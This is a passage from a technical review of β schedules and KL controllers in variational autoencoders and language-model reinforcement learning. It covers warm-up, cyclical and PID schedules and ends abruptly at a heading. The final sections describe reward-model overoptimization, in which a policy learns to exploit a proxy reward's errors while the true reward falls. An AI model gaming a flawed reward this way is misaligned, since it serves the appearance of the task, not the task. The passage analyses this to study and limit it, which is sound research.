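Practitioners also raise β along S-shaped and cosine curves. While β is below 1, storing information in the code lowers the loss for a flexible decoder, so the encoder and decoder can learn a useful code before the prior term reaches full strength. From step s onward, training uses the standard loss.

A warm-up could lead training to a solution that a constant β = 1 would have missed, or it could help training reach the same solution sooner. The second effect occurs in a simple model that can be solved exactly.

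### A linear autoencoder that forgets its warm-up

Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE*, study a linear encoder and decoder with a one-dimensional code. The data vary along one hidden direction with strength ρ and carry random noise of strength η in every dimension. The decoder's noise variance is set to 1, and training uses each example once. As the number of data dimensions grows, the random path of training approaches a deterministic one that a few equations describe.

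The main quantity is m, the overlap between the decoder's weights and the hidden direction. With a small learning rate it settles at

m = √(ρ + η − β) when β < ρ + η, and m = 0 otherwise

The paper's long expression for the error in the recovered signal simplifies to (√ρ − m)². Collapse is unavoidable when β ≥ ρ + η, however long training lasts. For ρ = η = 1, the threshold is β = 2.

| β | Overlap m | Error |
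|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 1.9 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 1 |

The error is smallest at β = η. Raising β has the same effect on the solution as assuming noisier data, and at β = η the assumed noise level is correct.

Ichikawa and Hukushima then let the strength rise as β(t) = tanh(γt), which starts at 0 and approaches 1 at a speed set by γ. They prove that training converges to the same point as with a constant β = 1, though the speed can differ. When ρ = η = 1 and the learning rate is 1, the model approaches its final state at a rate of about 0.38, while the gap 1 − β shrinks at a rate of 2γ. The slower rate determines how long convergence takes, so annealing delays it when γ is below about 0.19. At γ = 0.05, the gap needs about 69 units of time to shrink by a factor of a thousand, compared with 18 at the model's own rate.

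Training is faster with a well-chosen γ than with a constant β. At constant β, training plateaus for some time near m = 0, and the plateau lengthens as β grows, so a weak early pull plausibly shortens it.

Training a linear autoencoder is a non-convex problem because the output depends on products of encoder and decoder weights. Even so, as in a convex problem, the penalty schedule doesn't affect the final solution. When the penalty is below the threshold, the collapsed point is unstable, so training leaves it after any small disturbance and reaches the informative solution.

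The theorem on annealing covers a code with as many coordinates as the data have hidden directions. An extra coordinate fits noise whenever β is below η. When η = 1, a warm-up to β = 1 passes through this range, and Ichikawa and Hukushima find that the model with the extra coordinate converges very slowly at β = η. The warm-up's effects on that model could therefore last a long time, even if they eventually disappear.

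### Collapse as a phase transition

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, extend the threshold to nonlinear networks. They assume a Gaussian decoder, which predicts x from the code with a fixed noise variance s². Collapse is then a stable solution when

β s² > largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix

The largest eigenvalue is the variance along the direction in which the data vary most. In the linear model above, this eigenvalue is ρ + η and s² is 1, so the two thresholds are the same.

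They tested the rule by training networks at many strengths. For Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, the rule predicts collapse at β ≈ 22.15 when s² = 1, and the KL term of a convolutional model reached zero near that value. On CIFAR-10 photographs, reduced to 8 × 8 grey pixels, they varied s² instead, and collapse again occurred near the predicted value, 23.78. In the Fashion-MNIST model, collapse is not stable at the end of a warm-up to β = 1, because 1 is far below the threshold.

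Li and colleagues describe a phase transition because the KL term has a kink at the threshold, being positive below it and zero above it. The curves they fit to the KL term fall to zero without a jump. In the linear model, the informative solution shrinks until it merges with the collapsed one, so the two are never stable at the same β, and it makes no difference whether β rises or falls to its final value. A jump would have suggested a range of β in which both solutions are stable, where a rising schedule and a falling one could end at different solutions. The smooth fall is only indirect evidence against such a range, because they trained each model at one fixed β.

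They conclude that collapse is more than a failure of optimization. This is true for Gaussian decoders above the threshold, where collapse is a stable property of the objective. The conclusion does not apply to the text models of He and colleagues, which have autoregressive decoders. Those models collapse at β = 1 even though training can reach an informative solution with a better likelihood at the same β.

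### The length of the warm-up in text and image models

He et al. also varied the warm-up. Their standard version raised β from 0.1 to 1 over ten epochs and left the KL at zero on both text collections. They then raised β linearly from 0 to 1 over 30,000 to 120,000 steps. The third data set, OMNIGLOT, contains images of handwritten characters. The decoder used for it is also autoregressive, predicting each pixel from earlier ones. NLL is the negative log-likelihood.

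| Training | Yahoo NLL | Yahoo KL | Yelp NLL | Yelp KL | OMNIGLOT NLL | OMNIGLOT KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, 30,000 steps | 328.4 | 0.0 | 357.9 | 0.2 | 89.18 | 2.54 |
| Warm-up, 50,000 steps | 328.3 | 0.7 | 357.7 | 0.3 | 89.15 | 3.18 |
| Warm-up, 100,000 steps | 327.5 | 4.3 | 356.8 | 1.9 | 89.27 | 4.04 |
| Warm-up, 120,000 steps | 327.5 | 7.8 | 356.9 | 2.7 | 89.32 | 4.12 |
| Encoder first, β = 1 | 328.0 | 5.4 | 357.0 | 3.8 | 89.03 | 2.54 |
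| Encoder first and ten-epoch warm-up | 326.6 | 6.7 | 355.9 | 3.7 | 89.13 | 2.53 |

Every run in the table has the same final objective, but the text models end in clearly different states. On Yahoo, the model with the shortest warm-up collapsed, while the one with the longest had a KL of 7.8, 18 active coordinates out of 32, and a likelihood about one nat better. These are single figures, but on the text collections the standard warm-up had a standard deviation of at most 0.1 across five random seeds, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

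Between 100,000 and 120,000 steps on Yahoo, the KL nearly doubled and the likelihood did not change. This is roughly what a flat set of optima would look like, with the schedule determining how much information the code carries and the loss barely differing between the results.

He and colleagues explain the slow warm-ups by their resemblance to training with a constant, weaker β, but the two gave different results on Yahoo. A constant β = 0.4 gave a KL of 6.3 and a likelihood score of 328.7, which was noticeably worse than the slow warm-ups' score at a similar KL. Finishing at β = 1 evidently improved the model while the latent code still carried information.

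They also conclude that slow warm-up does not beat their own method, which trains the encoder first, on likelihood. On OMNIGLOT this holds for every warm-up length they tried. On Yahoo and Yelp, though, a warm-up of 100,000 steps did slightly better than their method at a constant β = 1. Only their method combined with a ten-epoch warm-up did better still. Adding this short warm-up improved the method's likelihood by more than a nat on both text collections, although the short warm-up had prevented nothing by itself.

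The comparison does not isolate the effect of the schedule. On text, the training program halved the learning rate whenever the validation loss stopped improving for two epochs and ended the run after five halvings, so a longer warm-up could change the learning rate and the number of steps as well as β. The best warm-up length also varied by dataset. Longer warm-ups were better on text, but on OMNIGLOT the likelihood was best with a warm-up of 50,000 steps and declined with longer ones. This need for tuning is one reason to adjust β by feedback, as ControlVAE does to hold the KL at a target and GECO does to meet a limit on the reconstruction error.

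*Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) summarizes 2019 findings by Lucas and colleagues. Different annealing schedules led to different final values of the bound on the data's log-probability, as a schedule effect would predict, but the models usually collapsed again once annealing ended. A difference measured soon after the warm-up may therefore be temporary. Similarly, He and colleagues found that on Yelp the KL rose during the standard warm-up while the mutual information stayed small, and the model then collapsed.

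### The cyclical schedule

Fu and colleagues repeat the warm-up several times. They divide T training steps into M cycles, and in each cycle β rises during a fraction R of the steps and then stays at 1:

τ = mod(t − 1, ⌈T/M⌉) / (T/M)

β_t = f(τ) if τ ≤ R, and β_t = 1 if τ > R

The function f rises from 0 to 1, and in the linear version f(τ) = τ/R. The defaults are M = 4 and R = 0.5. With T = 40,000, β rises from 0 to 1 over 5,000 steps, stays at 1 for another 5,000, then drops abruptly to 0 and rises again. At step 12,501, for example, τ is 0.25 and β is 0.5. Setting R = 0 gives a constant β = 1, and M = 1 with a small R gives an ordinary warm-up.

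Each return of β to zero is meant to give the decoder a better code. During the first warm-up, the code starts as noise. By the second, the encoder has trained under the full loss, so the decoder can learn from codes that are informative and spread out like the prior.

On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, Fu and colleagues compared a ten-epoch warm-up with the cyclical schedule over 40 epochs. Cycling raised the KL from 0.91 to 1.96 and lowered the reconstruction term from 101.73 to 100.51. The bound, which combines the two, improved only from −102.63 to −102.46. They recommend cycling the learning rate at the same time as β, and they also separated the effects of the two.

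| β | Learning rate | Reconstruction | KL | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One warm-up | Constant | 101.93 | 0.86 | −102.78 |
| Cyclical | Constant | 101.30 | 1.46 | −102.76 |
| One warm-up | Cyclical | 101.74 | 0.75 | −102.49 |
| Cyclical | Cyclical | 100.61 | 1.90 | −102.51 |

Fu and colleagues credit the improvement to β. The figures support this for the KL and reconstruction terms, but not for the bound. Cycling β changed the bound by 0.02, up in one comparison and down in the other, while cycling the learning rate improved it by 0.25 to 0.29. At β = 1, the schedule moved the model among solutions with nearly equal bounds, toward those with more information in the code.

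It is unclear how long this would last, because the schedules also end differently. With the default settings, the cyclical run trains at β = 1 for only its last five epochs, compared with the last thirty for the ordinary warm-up. If the KL was still falling when training stopped, a longer final phase would have narrowed the gap.

In a further test, Fu and colleagues capped β at 0.5. Both schedules then ended with a KL of about 9.5, but the cyclical run had a lower reconstruction error (95.22 versus 97.36). Its final objective, computed with β = 0.5, was better by about 2.2 nats. Better optimization or less overfitting could explain the improvement. Fu and colleagues observed less overfitting under cyclical schedules in other experiments.

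Cycling made the clearest practical difference in a model of telephone conversations, where the code helps to choose a reply. It raised the KL from 0.27 to 4.10, and the share of word sequences from the true replies that the model recovered (a BLEU-4 recall score) rose from 0.12 to 0.22. For one opening remark about choosing a college, the model trained with the ordinary warm-up almost always produced variations of "i'm not sure", while the cyclical model gave several different answers. Cycling mattered less when the loss also required the code to predict which words the reply contains, because this already made the decoder use the code. In that case, cycling raised the KL only from 14.06 to 15.55.

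### Different histories before the same final strength

Langer, Georgie and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Multimodal Integration in the Variational Autoencoder from an Information-Theoretic Perspective*, compare schedules that all end with a long phase at the same penalty strength. Their model combines vision, touch, sound, joint positions and motor commands from a humanoid robot. They trained 20 models for 80,000 epochs on each of four schedules.

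Langer and colleagues used four schedules for β. One held β at 1. Another lowered it from 1 to 0 during the first 1,000 epochs and kept it at 0. The other two were identical for the first 70,000 epochs. Every 80 epochs, β returned to 1 and then fell to 0, and it fell faster as training went on, so it spent more of each cycle at 0. For the last 10,000 epochs, one of these two schedules fixed β at 0 and the other fixed it at 1.

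The models with β = 1 throughout appear to have collapsed. Their prior term was close to zero, their prediction error was the highest of the four, and their reconstructions changed little when the researchers removed all of the input. The models that reached β = 1 after repeated falls got worse during the final phase, but their average prediction error stayed lower because of the different schedule.

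The difference between the groups may not be permanent. The models' sensitivity to their input fell rapidly after β went to 1, and one group had spent 80,000 epochs at that strength while the other had an uninterrupted stretch of only 10,000. Some of the comparisons also average over the whole final phase, including its beginning, when the models had just left the old schedule, which makes the difference look larger than it was at the end.

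The pair that finished at β = 0 also remained somewhat different. Without a prior term, the loss does not directly restrict where the codes lie, so an earlier pull can have a lasting effect, as it does on the flat part of a convex loss. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a changing schedule and then fixing β at 1, to get a model that maximizes the standard bound without collapsing. Their results make this plausible, but establishing it would require a longer final phase.

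### A form of collapse that a weaker pull may not prevent

A warm-up addresses collapse by weakening the prior term while the code is forming. *Exploring Social Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoder for Interaction Modeling* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2021) describes a failure with a different cause, in models that predict the paths of vehicles and pedestrians. During training, the encoder receives the past movements of everyone in the scene and the future path that the decoder has to reconstruct. That future path contains nearly all the information the decoder needs, so the model can reconstruct it well while ignoring the other vehicles. At test time the future path is unavailable, and the model has not learned how the vehicles influence one another.

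Tang and colleagues argue that lowering β could simply let the encoder take more information from the future path. Their vehicle experiments used a constant β of only 0.03, and the failure still occurred. On the Argoverse driving data, a standard model gave non-zero attention to 1.3% of the surrounding vehicles. Making the prior depend on past movements did not raise this share. When they also trained the model to predict paths without seeing the future, the share rose to 28.5%, and the error in the predicted final position fell from 4.17 to 3.52. The extra task made the missing information necessary for the predictions, which a weaker prior penalty had not done.

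## Controllers that hold divergence at a target

A controller adjusts β until the measured divergence matches a target the designer has chosen, whereas a warm-up follows the same curve regardless of the divergence that results.

### From a price to an amount

A fixed β acts as a price. In reinforcement learning, each further nat of divergence from the reference costs β units of reward, and the policy keeps moving while the gain exceeds the cost. The distance it covers depends on the reward. A target K fixes the distance and leaves the price open:

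maximize E[r] subject to KL(π ∥ π_ref) ≤ K

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the constraint into a penalty of unknown strength:

L(π, β) = E[r] − β ( KL(π ∥ π_ref) − K )

For any β, the term βK is a constant, so the best policy is the tilted reference. The next step is to find the β at which the tilted reference's divergence equals the target K. This β minimizes L, and the derivative of L with respect to β is K − KL. The search therefore raises β when the divergence is above K and lowers it when the divergence is below K, and most controllers use a version of this step.

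At the solution, β equals the extra reward that one more nat would buy. Write s = 1/β. For the tilted reference, E[r] is the derivative of log Z with respect to s, and KL = s E[r] − log Z. Differentiating the second equation gives dKL/ds = s dE[r]/ds, so

dE[r]/dKL = 1/s = β

In the three-response example from the first section, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raised the average reward from 1.06 to 1.59 and the divergence from 0.30 to 1.06. The average reward rose by about 0.7 per unit of added divergence, which is between the two values of β, as expected.

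### Multiplying every reward by a constant

The tilted reference depends on r and β only through r/β. Doubling every reward at a fixed β therefore has the same effect as halving β. In the example, a policy trained at β = 1 would move from probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 to 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, although the ranking of the responses and the relative gaps between them are unchanged. A controller with a target of 0.30 nats would instead settle at β = 2 and return the original policy. (Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference in either case, because Z absorbs it.)

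This matters because the scale of a learned reward is largely arbitrary. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, whose controller is the best known in language-model training, also normalized their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the reference. This normalization keeps a fixed β comparable between reward models.

The scale of the rewards doesn't change where a controller settles, but it can change how the controller gets there. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) shows that when the rewards grow by some factor, a controller that adds corrections to the multiplier follows the same path only if its starting value and all its gains grow by that factor too. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel removed most of this sensitivity by rescaling the penalty's gradient to the size of the reward's gradient. Training then looked nearly identical across a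 hundredfold range of reward scales.

### The rule for language models

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the models hard to compare. They therefore adjusted β after each measurement:

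e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β ← β (1 + 0.1 e)

The clip function limits values to the given range, and 0.1 is the gain. With a target of 6 nats, the value used for descriptive style, and a measured divergence of 9, the relative error is 3/6 = 0.5. Clipping reduces it to 0.2, so β grows by 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles after ln 2 / ln 1.02 ≈ 35 updates.

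| Measured KL | Relative error | After clipping | Change in β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −2% |
| 5.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1% |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 6.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.5% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | +2% |
| 60 | 9 | 0.2 | +2% |

The style runs used two million samples in batches of 1,024, which gives about 1,950 updates at one per batch, so 35 updates are less than 2% of training. Because the rule multiplies β, a change in reward scale requires a new starting value but not a new gain. If the rewards are ten times larger and the starting value stays the same, β needs about 116 updates at its maximum rate to increase tenfold.

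This rule changes log β in proportion to the error at each step, so log β is a running sum of past errors. Control engineers call this integral control, although Ziegler and colleagues call the rule a proportional controller in log space. β can stay constant only where the error is zero, so the rule has no permanent offset from its target. It also tends to overshoot, because the sum keeps growing until the error changes sign.

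A policy can meet the divergence target without being optimal. In a test with a known reward, the researchers estimated the tilted reference's expected reward at each divergence. After two million samples, their trained policies had clearly lower reward at the same divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. The finished policy of a controlled run therefore may not resemble the reference tilted using the run's last β.

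*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reused the rule with a gain of 0.2, which shortens the doubling time to about 18 updates. For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues kept β fixed instead of using the rule, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

### Doubling and halving in PPO

An older rule comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO. Their penalty measures divergence from the policy before the current update, so it is a trust region and not a pull toward a fixed reference. They argue that a single β is hard to choose because the right value differs between problems and changes as learning proceeds. After each policy update they measure the divergence d and apply two tests:

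if d < target / 1.5, β ← β / 2

if d > target × 1.5, β ← 2β

With a target of 0.01 nats, β stays the same when the divergence is between about 0.0067 and 0.015 nats and changes by a factor of two outside that range. One PPO correction is as large as 35 consecutive corrections under the language-model rule. These coarse steps are tolerable because each update starts from a new comparison policy, so an error in β affects only one small update. Schulman and colleagues report that the divergence was rarely far from the target and that the starting value of β hardly mattered.

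*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* compared an adaptive penalty with fixed penalties on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring each setting from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the best result. The adaptive penalty scored 0.68 to 0.74 across three targets, and fixed penalties scored 0.62 to 0.72 across four strengths, so the best adaptive setting beat the best fixed one by only 0.02. PPO's clipping method, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, scored 0.82 and became the standard version.

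A trust region does not limit the total distance from the base model, so *Beyond Importance Sampling* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains language models with two penalties, one on divergence from the last policy and one on divergence from the base model. It doubles or halves the first penalty's coefficient, β, to keep divergence from the last policy near 0.02, with β limited to between 0.01 and 5. The second penalty's coefficient stays fixed. The method ended with more reward and less divergence from the base model than PPO did, but it also changed how each sample enters the loss, so the result does not show how much the controller contributed.

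### Oscillation and PID control

Stooke and colleagues studied robots that earn reward for reaching goals and incur a cost for touching hazards. The usual method limits the average cost J to d by updating a multiplier λ:

λ ← max( 0, λ + K_I (J − d) )

This is integral control again. In most of the test environments, the cost overshot its limit or oscillated around it. The multiplier λ lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost because λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit. It therefore peaks just as the cost falls back through the limit, and the excess penalty then pushes the cost well below it.

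A simple linear model shows the same behaviour for a divergence penalty. Let u be the divergence minus its target and v be β minus the value it must finally reach:

du/dt = −a u − b v and dv/dt = k u

Here a is the speed at which the divergence settles under a constant β, b is the effect of β on the divergence, and k is the controller's gain. The divergence oscillates whenever kb exceeds a²/4, so either a slowly responding model or a fast controller can cause oscillation. With a = 0.2, b = 1 and k = 1, each swing is 53% as large as the one a full cycle earlier. Adding a term p·u to β makes β respond to the current error as well as to the sum of errors, and replaces a with a + bp. With p = 1, less than 1% of a swing remains after a full cycle.

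The added term is the P in PID control, which stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The full rule of Stooke and colleagues is

λ = max( 0, K_P (J − d) + K_I × (sum of past errors) + K_D × (latest rise in J) )

The derivative term reacts when the cost is rising but still below its limit, and in the tests it removed the overshoot. Proportional control damped most oscillations over a wide range of gains. Raising the integral gain alone also suppressed them, but it could make λ too sensitive to noise. With an integral gain of 0.1 on one four-legged robot task, λ jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward in the long run. An integral gain of 0.001 with a proportional term kept λ fairly steady and the reward high.

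*Saute RL* (2022), however, compared PID control with the ordinary multiplier update and found no significant difference after considerable tuning. On a car-driving task, both earned a reward of 2.91, with mean costs of 13.7 and 16.7. These experiments concern safety costs, and although the same equations apply to KL, the controller gains do not carry over.

### Capacity targets in autoencoders

In a variational autoencoder, a target for the KL term limits how much information the code can carry. The objective in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* sets this target directly:

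loss = −E[log p(x|z)] + γ | KL − C |

The penalty acts like β = γ when the KL is above C and like β = −γ when it is below, where it pushes the codes away from the prior. If γ is large enough, the KL stays close to C, and the effective strength there equals the reconstruction gain from one more nat. This strength is the constraint's multiplier, and the loss enforces the constraint without computing the multiplier.

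Raising C is meant to let the code take up one property of the data at a time. In the paper's test on images of simple shapes, a simplified model received the true position, scale, rotation and shape as inputs and learned how precisely to transmit each as C rose linearly from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats the model transmitted only position. Scale appeared in the reconstructions by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. The model transmits position first because a position error of a few pixels lowers the likelihood most. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) calls the method AnnealedVAE.

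### Constraining the reconstruction instead

Rezende and Viola (2018), in *Taming VAEs*, reverse the roles of the two terms. Their algorithm, GECO, minimizes the KL subject to a limit κ² on the squared reconstruction error:

loss = KL + λ ( E‖x − g(z)‖² − κ² )

where g(z) is the decoder's output. Dividing by λ shows that λ plays the role of 1/β. While reconstructions are worse than the limit, λ rises and the pull toward the prior becomes relatively weaker. Once they are better than the limit, λ falls and training uses the slack to compress the code. The motivation came from large image models that reduced their errors far below what a viewer could notice, at the cost of a very large KL.

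Rezende and Viola argue that a tolerable error is easier to choose than an amount of information. *Dynamic Narrowing of VAE Bottlenecks Using GECO and L0 Regularization* (2020) makes the same argument, on the grounds that a designer can judge reconstructions by looking at them. However, the method depends on the decoder needing the code. A strong autoregressive decoder might meet the error limit without the code, and λ would then fall until the code collapsed. Rezende and Viola rule this case out by restricting their analysis to decoders that predict each pixel independently given the code.

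They also observed that, as β rises, groups of reconstructions merge in ways that resemble abrupt transitions in physics, though they say the connection needs further analysis. If the error does jump at some β, no constant β can hold it at a value inside the jump, and a controller with such a target would keep moving β back and forth across that point.

### ControlVAE

Shao, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *ControlVAE*, keep the KL as the controlled quantity and adjust β by a proportional and an integral term. With e = target − KL,

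β = K_P / (1 + exp(e)) − K_I × (sum of e) + β_min

They left out the derivative term because the slope of a noisy measurement is mostly noise. For text they set K_P = 0.01 and K_I = 0.0001 and kept β between 0 and 1. The proportional term never exceeds 0.01, so β comes almost entirely from the integral term. If the KL stays 3 nats above target, β takes about 3,300 steps to rise from 0 to 1.

On the Penn Treebank with a Transformer decoder, the controller held the KL at targets of 1.5 and 3 nats. The KL collapsed under ordinary warm-ups of 20,000 and 50,000 steps, while cyclical schedules avoided collapse but did not settle at a stable KL. On telephone conversations, a target of 35 nats gave about 95,900 distinct word pairs in the generated replies, compared with 71,600 for a cyclical schedule. But the cyclical model's KL was only 21.5 nats, and lowering the controller's target to 25 reduced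 its count to 83,200. Much of the improvement evidently came from the larger KL rather than from how β reached its final value.

The two differ in the test on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

| Training | FID | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant β = 1 | 58.71 | 0.21 |
| Controller, target 170 | 58.75 | 0.29 |
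| Controller, target 180 | 57.57 | 0.24 |
| Controller, target 200 | 55.16 | 0.19 |

The ordinary model, trained at β = 1 throughout, had a KL of 170. When the controller was given that target, its β converged to 1 and the result was indistinguishable from the ordinary model's. Both runs ended with the same objective but reached it by different paths, so comparing them is close to a direct test for a schedule effect. There was no such effect in image quality over three seeds. The models with targets of 180 and 200 scored better, but their final pull was weaker.

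In the experiment on simple shapes, Shao and colleagues combined the controller with a rising target. β started high and fell to about 1.8 as the target reached 18 nats. With a final target of 16 nats, the model scored 0.563 on a standard measure of how cleanly the code separates the shapes' properties. FactorVAE, which adds a penalty designed to encourage this separation, also scored 0.563, and a model with a fixed multiplier of 100 scored 0.514. The controlled model reconstructed the images better than both.

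### Noise, unreachable targets and surplus divergence

A controller adjusts β using an estimate of the divergence from a batch of samples. Clipping the relative error limits how far a single bad estimate can move β, but it can also shift the divergence at which the controller settles. Suppose the target is 6 nats and the estimate is 5 in nine batches out of ten and 15 in the tenth, so that the mean is exactly on target. The relative error is −0.17 in each of the nine batches and +1.5 in the tenth, which is clipped to +0.2. The nine small negative errors then outweigh the positive one, so β keeps falling and the true divergence settles above 6.

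A controller cannot reach every target. In the three-response example, the largest possible divergence is −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats, which occurs when a policy always gives response C. With a higher target, the language-model rule would shrink β by 2% per update indefinitely. After 500 updates, β would be 0.00004 of its starting value, and if the target then came back within reach, β would need about 510 updates growing at the maximum rate to recover. Engineers call this wind-up. The usual remedies are to limit β and to stop adding up errors once β reaches a limit. Shao and colleagues do both, and advise choosing a target between the KL values that the largest and smallest permitted β produce.

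A reachable target can also be larger than the task needs. When a checker marks responses right or wrong, conditioning the reference on correctness gives a perfect policy with a divergence of −ln p, where p is the reference's success rate. This divergence is 0.69 nats for a prompt that the reference solves half the time. It reaches 6 nats only when the reference succeeds about once in 400 attempts. If the target is too large, the controller keeps weakening the penalty after reward has stopped improving. Nothing then opposes random drift or a gradual concentration on a few correct answers.

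With a learned reward, it is harder to tell when the target allows more divergence than the policy needs. Under a fixed β, the policy stops moving away from the reference once another nat of divergence would raise the reward by less than β. A controller instead lowers β until the divergence reaches the target. In the three-response example, the first 1.06 nats raise the average reward by 1.09, and the next 0.96 nats raise it by only 0.36. If the learned reward is flawed, these smaller, later gains may not be real improvements.

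This problem is worse with the capacity objective, which rewards increasing the divergence whenever it is below C. If C is too high, an autoencoder can reach it with codes that fit the prior badly but give the decoder no new information.

### Where controllers remain in use

Controllers have become uncommon in mainstream language-model training. Lambert reports that TRL, a widely used training library, still had one in version 0.11.4 but dropped it in a later rewrite. The open-instruct code base now uses a constant β of 0.05, and many recipes for training reasoning models have no reference penalty.

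PyTorch's TorchRL library still offers the 2019 rule as *AdaptiveKLController*, which takes a starting coefficient, a target and a horizon that sets how quickly β changes. In *PowerGenie*, Gao, Zou and colleagues (2026) train a model to design power-converter circuits. Their PPO baseline holds the divergence from a frozen reference near a target and keeps β within limits. There are also controllers for preference optimization that work on pairs of responses. For autoencoders, *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) still raises a capacity target gradually from zero.

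## Weakening or removing the reference penalty in language-model reinforcement learning

Early reinforcement learning on language models almost always included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and many recent recipes have dropped it. Whether dropping it does harm depends largely on where the reward comes from. A learned reward model makes mistakes that the policy can learn to exploit, and the penalty limits that exploitation. A program that checks answers makes fewer such mistakes, so the penalty is less needed.

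### What the penalty protects

A reward model learns from human comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The compared responses usually come from models close to the reference, so the scores are most reliable for responses the reference might give. As training moves the policy away from the reference, the policy produces responses unlike any in the comparisons. The reward model mistakenly scores some of these highly, and training makes them more frequent. The proxy reward then keeps rising while the gold reward falls, which is called overoptimization.

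The three-response example from the first section can reproduce this. The reference probabilities are again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Suppose response C is worthless but the reward model scores it too high, so the gold rewards are 0, 1 and 0.

| Policy | KL from reference | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
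| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| Limit as β falls to 0 | 2.30 | 2.00 | 0 |

The gold reward (last column) is highest at a β of about 1.1. A designer who could see it during training would stop there, but in practice only the proxy reward is visible.

### Gold reward as a function of divergence

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern without collecting new human judgments. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a substitute for people. With it they labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and on those labels they trained smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained GPT-3 policies against a proxy and scored the results with the large model. The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the reinforcement-learning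 runs fit

gold reward = d (a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants for a given proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at ln d = a/b − 1. The curve returns to zero, its starting value, at ln d = a/b, where d is e times as large as at the peak and the KL about 7.4 times as large. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If the fit holds that far out, a run would lose its whole gain after about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak.

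Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Training a proxy on more comparisons also helped. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are both normally distributed, then selecting for a high proxy score still raises the gold reward, though only by a fixed share of the proxy's gain (one half if the two variances are equal). Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must violate these assumptions or that some other failure is involved. The overrated response C is an example of such a failure, because its error is large and training makes it more likely.

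They also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. As in the comparison in the first section, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. A stronger penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much like stopping the run sooner. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold, they set β to zero in all their other experiments. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also restrained each update relative to a recent policy. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

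The result suggests that a schedule for β would affect the gold score only through the divergence at which the run ends. Two schedules that end at the same divergence would then get the same gold score, even if they produced different policies. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment held β constant in each run.

### What later work found

The curve also describes methods that train directly on preference pairs, rather than by reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic fit.

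Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible response has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The designer has M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. The average gain in gold reward is then at most

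σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The part with K comes from bounding the gain by K/t + tσ²/2, which holds for every positive t. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ minimizes this bound and gives σ√(2K). The other part comes from the data's limited coverage. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about N = 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 ln N).

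The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. If the number of comparisons rises a hundredfold, the budget should rise by only about 4.6 nats, since ln 100 is about 4.6. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. They obtained their policies by picking the best of several samples or by tilting the reference, so the fit does not cover the policies that arise during training. The bound also levels off once K exceeds what the data support, and does not itself predict a fall.

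### Whether a budget helps when the reward is wrong

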